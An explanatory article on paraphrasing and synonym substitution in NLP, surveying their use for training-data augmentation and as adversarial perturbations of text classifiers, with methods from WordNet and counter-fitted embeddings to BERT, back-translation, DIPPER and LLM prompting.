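# Paraphrasing and synonym substitution in natural language processing: as data augmentation and as adversarial perturbation

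## What a rewrite changes and what it must keep

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that handle human language. A classic NLP task is text classification, in which a program called a text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might classify a film review as positive or negative, or a news story as sport or finance. Developers usually train the classifier on examples rather than write rules for it. They collect texts whose correct category, called the label, people have already decided, and divide them into a training set and a test set. The classifier learns from the training set. The test set is not used in training, so developers can use it to measure how often the classifier is right about new texts. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built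 one such collection from news articles, with 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts in four categories.

A rewrite is a rewording of a text intended to keep its meaning. It may be a synonym substitution, which replaces single words and leaves the sentence structure unchanged, or a paraphrase, which reworks a whole sentence or passage and may change its words, structure, order and style. For data augmentation, researchers add reworded copies of existing examples to a training set, because labelled text is expensive and rewording a sentence by computer costs almost nothing. They also test trained models by giving them rewrites and checking whether their answers change, which would show that the answers depended on the wording.

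### One review, four rewrites

Take a one-line review: "The plot is slow, but the acting saves the film."

| What changes | Rewritten review |
|---|---|
| A synonym | The plot is slow, but the acting rescues the film. |
| Sentence structure | The plot is slow, but the film is saved by the acting. |
| Word order | The acting saves the film, but the plot is slow. |
| Style | Slow plot, sure, but wow, the acting totally saves this movie. |

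The synonym swap changes one word in ten. Its success depends on word sense, the meaning a word has in its context. "Save" can also mean "economise", but that sense doesn't fit a sentence about acting that saves a film. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which changes meaning when "competition" replaces "race". Near-synonyms can also express different attitudes. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, observe that saying a bus "crams in" 40 students expresses a different evaluation of the situation from saying it "seats" 40 students, though the number is the same.

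Turning a clause into the passive keeps nearly all the words, but the two nouns must trade places when the verb form changes, or the meaning changes too. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" does not mean the same as "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", because the names have stayed in place. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested pairs like these on two classifiers for duplicate questions, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The classifiers were wrong on 65.8% and 98.6% of the pairs with the same meaning, respectively, and on 97.4% and 100% of the pairs with different meanings. One would expect such error rates if the classifiers relied only on the order of the names.

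The reordered review has the same ten words as the original and reports the same two facts, but it now ends on the complaint. The word "but" emphasises whatever follows it, so a reader guessing the star rating might well guess one star lower. Other reorderings would not bother a human reader but still change a classifier's output. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labelled "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" negative, then labelled "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" positive.

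A change of style roughly preserves the opinion but changes who seems to be giving it. Gohsen and colleagues count even rewriting a tweet in Shakespearean English as paraphrase. In the film review, "wow" and "totally" arguably make the opinion a little warmer than in the original.

Researchers have never agreed on how strict to be about a difference like "a little warmer". Bhagat and Hovy accept rewrites with approximately the same meaning, which they call quasi-paraphrases, and list 25 kinds of change that produce them. They tried nearly every kind on ten sentences and had two annotators judge the results. Synonym substitution gave an acceptable paraphrase 95% of the time, a switch between active and passive 85%, and a change of tense 70%. Replacing a machine with its operator ("the plane took off" becomes "the pilot took off") worked only 30% of the time. The samples are tiny. The researchers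 had also checked by hand that each sentence used the word in the intended sense, so a program working without that check would probably score below 95%. The standard was also loose. One kind of change on the list turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube", which doesn't matter for a program that sorts news by topic but would cause serious errors in one that checks facts.

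### The assumption behind both uses

Data augmentation and testing both assume invariance, meaning that if a rewrite x′ means the same as the original text x, then both have the same correct label y. Someone enlarging a training set can add the pair (x′, y) without paying anyone to label x′. Someone testing a classifier can count any answer on x′ other than y as an error. A tester who does not know y can still compare the classifier's answers on x and x′, because if they differ, at least one is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test.

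An adversarial example is an altered input that a model gets wrong although it got the original right and the correct answer has not changed. Chen and colleagues express this with a labelling oracle O, an imaginary judge who always knows the correct label. For a classifier f that is right about x, an adversarial example is any x′ from the permitted set of rewrites for which

f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x).

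An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples against a given model, and its attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which it finds one. Suppose the attacker has a candidate set of four possible replacements for each of the words "plot", "slow", "acting", "saves" and "film" in a ten-word sentence. Counting the original words, there are five options in each of five places, so the sentence has 5⁵ = 3,125 versions. The number of versions grows exponentially with the length of the text, which is why Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, argue that data augmentation cannot cover them all.

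A computer can quickly check the condition on f but not the condition on O, because no oracle exists, so most methods assume the condition on O holds. When it doesn't, augmentation adds a mislabeled example to the training set, and testing counts a correct prediction as an error.

Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay the same under valid rewrites. A rewrite is valid if it keeps the correct label and human readers judge that it keeps the meaning. Unchanged answers alone don't make a classifier good, because one that gave every text the same answer would pass every invariance test. Chen and colleagues call inputs "obstinate" when the correct label changes but the model's answer does not. In one pair of duplicate questions about analog and digital systems, they replaced "difference" with "sameness" in just one of the questions. The classifier still labelled the pair as duplicates,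 with 97.6% confidence.

### Same meaning and same label

A change is meaning-preserving if it keeps what the text says, and label-preserving if it keeps the correct answer for the task. Keeping the meaning is usually enough to keep the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an exception, in which the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", an old word for the same thing, keeps the meaning but changes the correct label from Modern to Early Modern English. The same problem arises whenever the label depends on the wording itself. For example, rewriting a film review in a chatty style would spoil it as training data for a program that recognises authors or rates formality.

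A rewrite can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. A program that sorts web pages by subject should file both "Cheap flights to Lisbon" and "Cheap flights to Oslo" under travel. Ribeiro and colleagues made similar swaps in tweets to airlines, such as changing San Jose to Denver, and expected the sentiment label to stay the same. In late 2019 the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed this test on 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of cases, respectively. These count as failures even though the swaps changed what the tweets meant.

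Yet the same swap is unsafe when the task is to detect duplicate questions. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but replacing England with Turkey in only the second question means they no longer are. Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends on both the change and the task. Preserving meaning is appealing because it works for most tasks without having to consider each one. But it is hard to do, and many of the rewrites that attacks find fail to preserve meaning.

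### What counts as a small change

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where it is easier to define. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the definition as f(x′) = y′ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. This means that the model assigns the altered image x′ to the target class y′, and the total difference in pixel values between x′ and the original image x is at most ε. The limit ε is meant to keep the change too faint to see, so the correct label can be assumed to stay the same.

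Text needs its own definition of a small change, because edits to text can't be imperceptible the way edits to an image can. Morris and colleagues point out that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable, and a reader who compares them will find the replaced word. An attacker also can't change a word by a tiny amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* when they adapted image methods to text. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but "film" can only be replaced with another word in the dictionary.

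The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a rewrite changes the meaning. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" changes the meaning of Shakespeare's line by replacing one word. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean the same but have no words in common.

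Researchers therefore try to measure distance in meaning, and for that they use embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a program learns from the contexts in which a word occurs, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Papernot and colleagues used 128 numbers per word. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. To compare two vectors u and v, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

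cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), the dot product is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Chen and colleagues use that value as the minimum for admitting a word to a synonym set. The cosine between two sentence embeddings is called the sentence similarity, and it serves as an automatic but imperfect measure of whether the sentences mean the same thing. Opposites such as "slow" and "fast" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings can be similar. Some attacks therefore use word embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart.

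A measure of distance also lets researchers loosen the invariance assumption. In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) object that a small change to a sentence on the border between two sentiments can rightly change the answer. They divide the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs, rather than requiring the answer to stay fixed. A ratio that is large compared with what is normal for real data suggests a mistake. This handles borderline cases sensibly, but it depends entirely on having a good measure of distance.

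A rewrite sometimes has to do more than preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues also consider whether it is grammatical, how much its characters overlap with the original's, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which of these matter depends on the purpose. A plagiarist, for example, needs the stolen essay to stay grammatical. Suspicion of tampering doesn't matter for an illegal copy of a book, because the people who download it know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

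### From translation to adversarial text

Paraphrase research developed alongside machine translation. Two translators of the same book seldom choose the same words. In *Extracting Paraphrases from a Parallel Corpus* (2001), Barzilay and McKeown used this variation to collect paraphrases automatically from several English translations of the same text. Later researchers reasoned that two English phrases with the same foreign translation probably mean the same thing. A closely related method, back-translation, produces a paraphrase by translating a text into another language and back.

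Data augmentation was easier with images at first, because a flipped or rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Zhang and colleagues found no equivalent for text, where the exact order of the characters carries the syntax and the meaning. They wrote that having people rephrase the sentences would be best, but some of their training sets had millions of examples, so they used a thesaurus instead. *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021) credits them as the first to do so.

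Adversarial text followed a year later, when Papernot and colleagues made a film-review classifier wrong about all 2,000 reviews in its training set by changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The attack didn't require the changes to preserve meaning, which the researchers left to future work. Later attackers mostly used only synonyms so that they could assume the correct label stayed the same.

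Language models then became a source of rewrites. A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Ribeiro and colleagues gave RoBERTa "I really ___ the flight" and got back "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", but also "regret". These verbs all fit the gap, so a person still has to sort them by meaning. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude or Llama, writes whole passages word by word and can paraphrase on request. *Text Data Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Chai, Xie and Qin, 2025) finds this technique in many recent augmentation methods.

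By October 2026, testers could take rewrites from a catalogue, *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which offers 68 alterations in 11 families. Unusually, Tran also measured how well the alterations keep the meaning. An LLM judge compared 313 pairs of original and altered text and rated the meaning unchanged in 100% of pairs with formatting changes, 74% with word-level changes, and 15% with changes intended to alter the content. The word-level family includes typos and dropped words as well as synonyms.

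## How rewrites are produced, from single words to whole sentences

A program substitutes a synonym by picking a word in the text, listing possible replacements, discarding those that don't fit and inserting one of the rest. Methods differ mainly in the source of the candidates, which may be a dictionary, an embedding space or a language model. Paraphrasing a whole sentence requires generating new text, which allows larger changes but makes a change in meaning more likely.

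### Dictionaries and word senses

WordNet is a database of English words that lexicographers at Princeton University compiled by hand. It lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. A program needs no training to use it, and a look-up takes very little computation. Researchers still use WordNet. For example, a benchmark of augmentation methods by Inoshita (2026), *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, includes EDA, a 2019 procedure that replaces random words with WordNet synonyms. EDA also inserts, swaps and deletes words at random, and a deletion can remove a "not".

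WordNet substitution usually goes wrong by choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the example "I highly recommend it" from a review. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms in the sense of pushing for something. A program that pools the synonyms of both senses, as some attacks do, can produce "I highly urge it". To avoid this, a program can first run word sense disambiguation, which picks the sense that suits the context, and then use only the synonyms of that sense. Disambiguation also makes mistakes, and even a synonym of the right sense can sound awkward, as in "I highly commend it".

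WordNet also records broader terms, such as "dog" for "chihuahua", and some programs use these as replacements. Wahle points out that they work only in some sentences. "My dog is sick" is a fair paraphrase of "My chihuahua is sick", because both refer to the same animal. But "I dislike dogs" is not a fair paraphrase of "I dislike chihuahuas", because the speaker may love other dogs.

Many words have no synonym to look up. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) collected 172,925 different nouns, verbs and adjectives from educational web pages, and WordNet had single-word synonyms for 20.7% of them. Those words made up 31.4% of the uses in the collection. The share would be higher in ordinary text, because the researchers kept at most 25 uses of each word, which underrepresents common words.

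A thesaurus offers more words but is less selective. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) gathered candidate replacements for 1,132 words in context, drawing on *Roget's Thesaurus* and an earlier study in which people had suggested replacements from memory. They then asked up to ten annotators whether they would consider using each candidate if they were writing the sentence. Each word had about 61 candidates, of which a majority of annotators accepted only four on average. In a sentence praising someone's "straightforward honesty", 80% of annotators accepted "genuine" and 10% accepted "level", though the thesaurus lists both under "straightforward".

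The long list was still useful, because 42.5% of the acceptable substitutes came only from the thesaurus and had been missed by the people working from memory. Recognising a good synonym is easier than thinking of one, which is a reason to collect many candidates and filter them afterwards.

### Neighbours in an embedding space

A program can also take as candidates the words whose embeddings are nearest to the original word's. This needs only a publicly available file of vectors and works for any word in the file. But the candidates may include opposites, such as "inexpensive" for "expensive", because ordinary embeddings place opposites close together.

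In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) introduced a way to fix this. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors in finished embeddings using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The researchers applied it to GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, and compared the nearest neighbours before and after.

| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
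|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The method measures the distance between two vectors as d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. It also uses the function τ(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. If v stands for the original vectors and v′ for the adjusted ones, the procedure minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

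C = k₁·AR + k₂·SA + k₃·VSP

The antonym penalty, AR, is the sum of τ(1 − d(v′_u, v′_w)) over all listed antonym pairs (u, w). If the vectors for "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.8, their distance d is 0.2, so the pair adds 0.8 to the total. The penalty shrinks as the vectors separate and reaches zero at a right angle, after which it no longer pushes them apart.

The synonym penalty, SA, is the sum of τ(d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ) − γ) over all listed synonym pairs. The researchers set γ to 0, so a synonym pair adds to the total until its two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

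With only these two penalties, the listed words would move away from their original neighbours. The third penalty, vector space preservation (VSP), discourages this. It sums τ(d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over each word i and every word j originally within a distance of 0.2 of i. A pair that started 0.10 apart and is now 0.25 apart adds 0.15, and a pair that has moved closer together adds nothing.

Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three penalties equal weight. They used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. They then compared the distances between vectors with human similarity ratings for 999 word pairs. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the vectors and the people put the pairs in the same order, rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe. Pushing antonyms apart helped more than pulling synonyms together.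 Using only antonyms from WordNet raised the correlation to 0.52, while using only synonyms from PPDB, a large paraphrase database, raised it to 0.46. The adjustment also corrected some pairs that were on neither list, such as "happiness" and "luck", which the original vectors had placed too close together.

According to *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), counter-fitting moves the vectors of a pair without considering their relation to other words. Its successor, ATTRACT-REPEL, compares each pair with other words in the same batch and moves the vectors only if one of those words is in the wrong place relative to the pair. For example, it pulls two synonyms together if another word in the batch is closer to one of them than they are to each other.

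Neither procedure distinguishes between a word's senses. Each word still has a single vector, so "recommend" has the same neighbours in a film review as in travel advice. Some neighbours are also related words rather than synonyms, such as "BBC" for "British".

### Infilling and reconstruction

A masked language model takes the context into account. Two ways of using one for substitution look alike but give different candidates. In infilling, a program hides the word and asks the model what could go in the gap. In reconstruction, it leaves the word in place and takes the model's predictions for that position anyway. For a sentence S whose i-th word is to change, the two methods rank each candidate c by

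- infilling: P(c at position i | S with word i masked)
- reconstruction: P(c at position i | S)

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) chose reconstruction and explained why with the example "I like the cat." If a program masks "cat", nothing in the sentence makes "cat" more likely than "dog", and "I like the dog" is just as fluent. Reconstruction also takes less computation, because one run of the model gives predictions for every position in the sentence, whereas infilling needs a new run for each masked word. *BAE* (2020), an attack that appeared at about the same time, masks the word instead. Chiang and Lee swap the two attacks' methods in their description, but this doesn't affect their comparison of infilling and reconstruction, because they ran BERT both ways themselves.

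A drawback of reconstruction is that the word in the input dominates the predictions. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) reports that reconstruction gave little besides synonyms and inflected forms of the original word, while the other way of querying the model gave words that suited the context but could be far from the original in meaning. Both methods can produce antonyms, so Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove them for sentiment tasks.

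Several methods fall between hiding the original word from the model and leaving it fully visible. *LSBert* (2020), a system for replacing difficult words with simpler ones, gives BERT the original sentence followed by a copy with the word masked, so BERT fills the gap with the original word still in its input. The system keeps the ten most likely words, excluding forms of the original. For "perched" in "the cat perched on the mat", its top three were "sat", "seated" and "hopped". Other researchers partially hid the word by setting random parts of its embedding to zero. *LexSubCon* (2021) instead blends the word's embedding with the average embedding of its synonyms, which keeps the input near the right meaning without specifying one particular word.

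Rare words cause a further difficulty because BERT divides them into pieces and predicts each piece separately. Li and colleagues tried all the combinations of predicted pieces and ranked them by their probability under BERT. With 48 predictions per piece, a word in three pieces has 48³ = 110,592 combinations, most of which are not words.

### One headline, three candidate sets

Chiang and Lee published the 30 candidate replacements that each of three methods produced for several words in the news headline "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The table shows some good and bad ones.

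| Word | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT infilling | BERT reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | personal, confidential, owned, undercover, soldier | google, my, ukrainian, facebook, baltimore | independent, personal, own, official, public |
| Team | squad, group, panel, computer, appliance | company, investor, project, helicopter, charity | crew, group, firm, division, weekend |
| Sets | establishes, defines, determines, betting, toys | announced, estimated, predicted, google, first | announces, establishes, specifies, reaches, draws |

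The counter-fitted neighbours include "soldier" because "private" can also mean a soldier, and the vector has no information about which meaning the headline uses. "Appliance" and "toys" are harder to explain, but they may be a by-product of translation. Mrkšić and colleagues took their synonym pairs from PPDB, a collection of English phrases that share a foreign translation. The Spanish word *equipo* means both "team" and "equipment", and the French word *jeu* can mean either a set or a game. "Jeu" itself is among the 30 candidates for "sets".

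Infilling produced plausible words to put before "team" in a headline, such as "google" and "ukrainian", but they change who is launching the rocket. Reconstruction produced words closer in meaning, including acceptable substitutes such as "independent", "crew" and "announces", but it also replaced "private" with "public", which reverses the meaning. With all three methods, a program still has to find the few good candidates, since on average fewer than two of the 30 were WordNet synonyms for any sense of the original word.

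These lists contain 30 candidates because an attack needs many options. Someone who wants extra training data can take only the likeliest candidate, which is safer. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, masked random words, filled the gaps with BERT's likeliest predictions and checked a tenth of the results by hand. Between 95% and 97% were valid, and most of the faults involved names. They counted a new text as valid if it was a paraphrase that kept its label. The labels were topics, sentiments or the intentions behind requests, and a slightly wrong word seldom changes, for example, the topic of a news story.

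### Asking an LLM for synonyms

An LLM can suggest synonyms without a dictionary if the prompt includes the sentence and marks the word. The prompt can also specify that the synonyms should have the right sense and grammatical form. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. One of their sentences was about a "free zone" in Dubai, where companies trade under special rules. GPT-3's best ten suggestions for "zone" included "district", "area", "region", "sector" and "section", and most annotators accepted each of these. BERT, with the word masked, gave "district", "area" and "region" but also "park" and "haven". However, GPT-3 repeated itself a great deal, and only 13 of its 64 suggestions for "zone" were different.

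Lee and colleagues scored each system on its top ten suggestions. Precision, P, is the share of the ten that most annotators accepted. Recall, R, is the number of accepted words in the ten divided by the number it could have found there. The score is 2PR/(P + R), here out of 100. For "zone", the annotators had accepted seven words and GPT-3 found five of them, so P is 5/10, R is 5/7 and the score is 59. Over the whole test set, the averages were much lower:

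| Source of candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| BERT, word masked | 10.7 |
| BERT, word left in place | 15.7 |
| BERT, word partially hidden | 17.2 |
| GPT-3 | 22.7 |

The strict scoring lowers every figure because it counts a good suggestion as wrong if the annotators never saw it, as happened with GPT-3's "precinct". When the researchers ignored words the annotators hadn't seen, GPT-3 scored 34.6 and a second group of people scored 48.8. People disagree about synonyms, so a system can't be expected to reach 100. Current LLMs are far stronger than GPT-3 and would presumably score higher.

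By 2026, researchers were combining these sources. Zheng and Shani needed in-context synonyms for 2.33 million uses of words to train language models to treat different wordings of the same meaning alike. They took candidates from two LLMs and WordNet. Llama 3.3 was given the sentence, while Qwen2.5 and WordNet were given only the word and its part of speech. A third LLM then judged which candidates could replace the word in the sentence without changing its meaning or grammatical form. They ran this check three times for each use and kept any candidate that passed at least once, because a single run might miss a borderline synonym.

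For "safety" in the phrase "practice the following sun safety tips", the judge kept three of 43 candidates: "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security" here but accepted it in 22 of the 25 collected sentences containing "safety". A fixed list of synonyms could not make that distinction. "Care" is more doubtful because it passed in only one of the three runs. The judge also accepted at least one misspelling, "safeguat". It found no acceptable synonym for about a fifth of the word uses, mostly names, codes and specialised terms such as "insulin", which a program should leave unchanged.

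The method takes far more computation than a dictionary look-up because it runs large models several times for every word in every sentence. That may be reasonable for a dataset that researchers build once and reuse. Prompting a single LLM is simpler for occasional synonyms.

### Making the new word fit

A good synonym can still make the sentence ungrammatical. Dictionaries list words in their base form, so a program that looks up "saves" finds "rescue" and has to turn it into "rescues". Other words may need to change as well. If "answer" replaces "reply" in "a reply", the article has to become "an".

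Most systems filter candidates by part of speech. A tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, processes the sentence before and after the swap, and the system rejects the candidate if the label changes. In the headline, this would remove "betting" and "toys" as replacements for the verb "sets". Some filters are looser. TextFooler, a 2020 attack that uses counter-fitted neighbours, lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

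Inflected forms need their own filter, because a part-of-speech check can't separate "recommend" from "recommends", which are both verbs. A program can reduce every candidate to its base form and discard those that match the original word, which removes the inflected forms that reconstruction tends to produce. It can then put the remaining candidates into the form the sentence requires. Zheng and Shani added a rule for prefixes. If the text has "non-judgmental", their program doesn't treat "judgmental" as a separate word, because a synonym for "judgmental" would mean the opposite of "non-judgmental".

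Grammar checkers are a weak substitute for these filters. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. It missed the error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". A system that relies on such a checker will therefore let through many substitutions that only change a verb's ending.

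### Translating there and back

The simplest way to rewrite a whole sentence is back-translation, which means translating it into another language and then back. The program that translates it back has no access to the original English, so it produces the wording it calculates to be most probable. Researchers first used the method to make extra training data for translation systems. It is still common. Inoshita's benchmark, for example, uses MarianMT, a family of free translation models, to translate English into German and back.

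Developers can control only the intermediate language and the translation program. A language distant from English usually changes the sentence more than a closely related one does. Some developers use several intermediate languages. Chai and colleagues describe a dialogue system, AuGPT, whose makers sent each sentence through ten languages to get ten different versions.

Back-translation fails when the intermediate language lacks a distinction that English makes. Finnish has one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so translating back into English can produce the wrong one. Idioms and unusual names can also be mistranslated, and an error in either direction ends up in the final text. Back-translation can also produce too little variety. When Cegin and colleagues checked their results by hand, 98% to 99% were valid, but most were duplicates.

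The same researchers recorded the time and money each method took to make 15 new versions of each of 100 texts per label. Substitution with BERT took 37 minutes and cost about $0.30. Back-translation took 47 minutes and about $3, and paraphrasing with an LLM took 70 minutes and about $5. Asking an LLM only to swap words for synonyms cost the same as asking it for a full paraphrase. These figures are for 2024 models, but they show why the older methods have survived, since a tenfold difference in price matters to someone rewriting millions of texts.

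### Choosing the sentence structure

Back-translation doesn't let the user control what changes. The system in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) lets the user choose the structure of the new sentence. The user supplies a sentence and a target parse, a diagram of how phrases make up a sentence. For example, the review from the previous section, "The plot is slow, but the acting saves the film," could become "Although the plot is slow, the acting saves the film" if the target parse begins with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

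To train the system, the researchers used back-translation on a very large scale to make pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. They then ran a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, over the pairs. The network learned to produce the second sentence of each pair from the first sentence and the parse of the second. In tests, the paraphrases followed the requested structure and were as good as those from a similar system that did not control structure.

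No syntactic structure suits every sentence. A short statement such as "It rained" has nothing to put in a subordinate clause, so a system that has to produce one must invent content. The user also has to know what a parse is to specify the structure. Today users can ask an LLM in ordinary words to begin with the subordinate clause, though the output may not always follow the instruction.

Rules give tighter control. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for simple replacements that would change a model's answers on many inputs. They paraphrased individual questions with translation models and kept the paraphrases that changed the answer. They then generalised the wording changes into rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun, and selected a small set that applied widely. People read examples and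 discarded the rules that changed the meaning.

A person can approve a rewrite rule once and apply it to a million sentences with almost no extra work. The result is also easy to explain, because everyone can see what changed. But each rule covers only a narrow pattern, and most have exceptions. For example, changing "What" to "Which" works in "What colour is the car?" but turns "What time is it?" into the odd "Which time is it?" Rules remain useful for tests in which only one thing should vary, such as whether a question contains "What is" or "What's".

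### Changing the style

Style transfer means rewriting a text in another manner, such as more formally, while keeping its content. Few pairs of texts that say the same thing in two styles exist for training a system. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020), Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer created such pairs by paraphrasing texts in one style, for example Shakespeare's, which removed much of what was distinctive. They then trained a model to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. To put a new sentence into Shakespearean English, the system first paraphrases it and then applies that model.

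The main risk is that changing a text's style can also change the attitude it expresses. A model trained on angry tweets, for example, may make a mild complaint sound furious. Developers now usually describe the style in a prompt to an LLM. CoTAM, one of the methods in Inoshita's benchmark, has the LLM first reason about a text's features and then rewrite it, changing only the features the user names. This makes the intended change explicit, but it works only if the LLM can change one feature without affecting the others.

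### DIPPER and its two controls

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrase model built to test whether paraphrasing defeats detectors of machine-written text. Earlier paraphrase models mostly worked on one sentence at a time. DIPPER can rewrite a whole paragraph, merge or split its sentences, and take account of the surrounding text.

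The user sets two numbers between 0 and 100, one for how many of the words change and one for how much their order changes. A high setting for words and a low one for order keeps the paragraph's points in sequence but rewords them. Reversing the settings keeps much of the vocabulary and moves the sentences around.

The researchers took their training data from foreign novels that had been translated into English more than once, much as Barzilay and McKeown had done in 2001. They matched paragraphs from different translations and calculated how much each pair differed in words and in order. They then trained the model to produce one paragraph of a pair when given the other and these two values. The model thus learned from human translations what a difference of, say, 60 looks like.

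DIPPER has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so it needs a powerful graphics processor but not a data centre. Higher settings increase the risk of changing the meaning. Its training on translations of novels is also unusual for a paraphrasing model, because literary translators make changes that would be errors in a contract or a medical report. DIPPER is still useful when an experiment needs a controlled amount of change, which is difficult to specify in a prompt.

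### Prompting an LLM to paraphrase

Most new work uses a general-purpose LLM. Seven of the 11 methods in Inoshita's benchmark depend on one, and none uses a model built for paraphrasing. The simplest of the seven gives Llama 3.1 a training example and a fixed instruction to reword it without changing the meaning. Another, AugGPT, prompts for several paraphrases at once. Cegin and colleagues also used simple prompts, which didn't specify how much to change, and all the paraphrases they checked by hand were valid.

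Their texts were mostly short reviews, headlines and requests, and they were checking whether each paraphrase kept its label. A text full of facts needs stricter instructions, because a small change to a name or number can make it false. For example:

> Rewrite the text below so that it says exactly the same thing in different words. Change the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary. Copy all names, numbers, dates, units and quotations exactly. Keep the meaning of every negation, and of words that limit a claim, such as "all", "only", "some" and "may". Do not add, explain or leave out anything. Keep roughly the same length and tone. Return only the rewritten text.

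The instruction is for the LLM to copy names but to keep the *meaning* of negations, because copying the word "not" doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives. For example, a careless paraphrase of "Harlow Pumps did not recall all 312 units it sold before 4 May" would be "Harlow Pumps recalled none of the 312 units it sold before 4 May." This keeps the name, number and date and is still negative, but it makes a much stronger claim. "At least one of the 312 units Harlow Pumps sold before 4 May escaped recall" is accurate, though it contains no negative word. A program can easily check that names and numbers have survived, but it can't check a negation by looking for "not".

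Instructions only partly control how LLMs paraphrase. Inoshita found that LLMs tended to make texts longer. Their paraphrases also drift towards the LLM's usual style, so paraphrases of a thousand reviews by different people may sound alike. Wahle found that even advanced models had trouble distinguishing the kinds of change that make up a paraphrase, although training on labelled examples helped. An LLM told to change only the word order may therefore replace a few words as well.

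The table sets out the main methods, with the control each one offers and the fault to look for first.

| Method | What changes | Control | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Single words | Choice of word and sense | Synonym of the wrong sense |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | Single words | Number of neighbours and minimum similarity | Related word that isn't a synonym |
| Infilling | Single words | Which word to mask | Fluent word with another meaning |
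| Reconstruction | Single words | Which word to replace | Another form of the same word, or its opposite |
| LLM synonyms | Single words | Written instructions | Repeated suggestions, altered names |
| Back-translation | Wording and some structure | Intermediate language | Little change, or a lost distinction |
| Syntax-controlled paraphrase | Sentence structure | Target parse | Structure that doesn't suit the sentence |
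| Rules | One short pattern | Exact, with human approval | Narrow coverage and odd exceptions |
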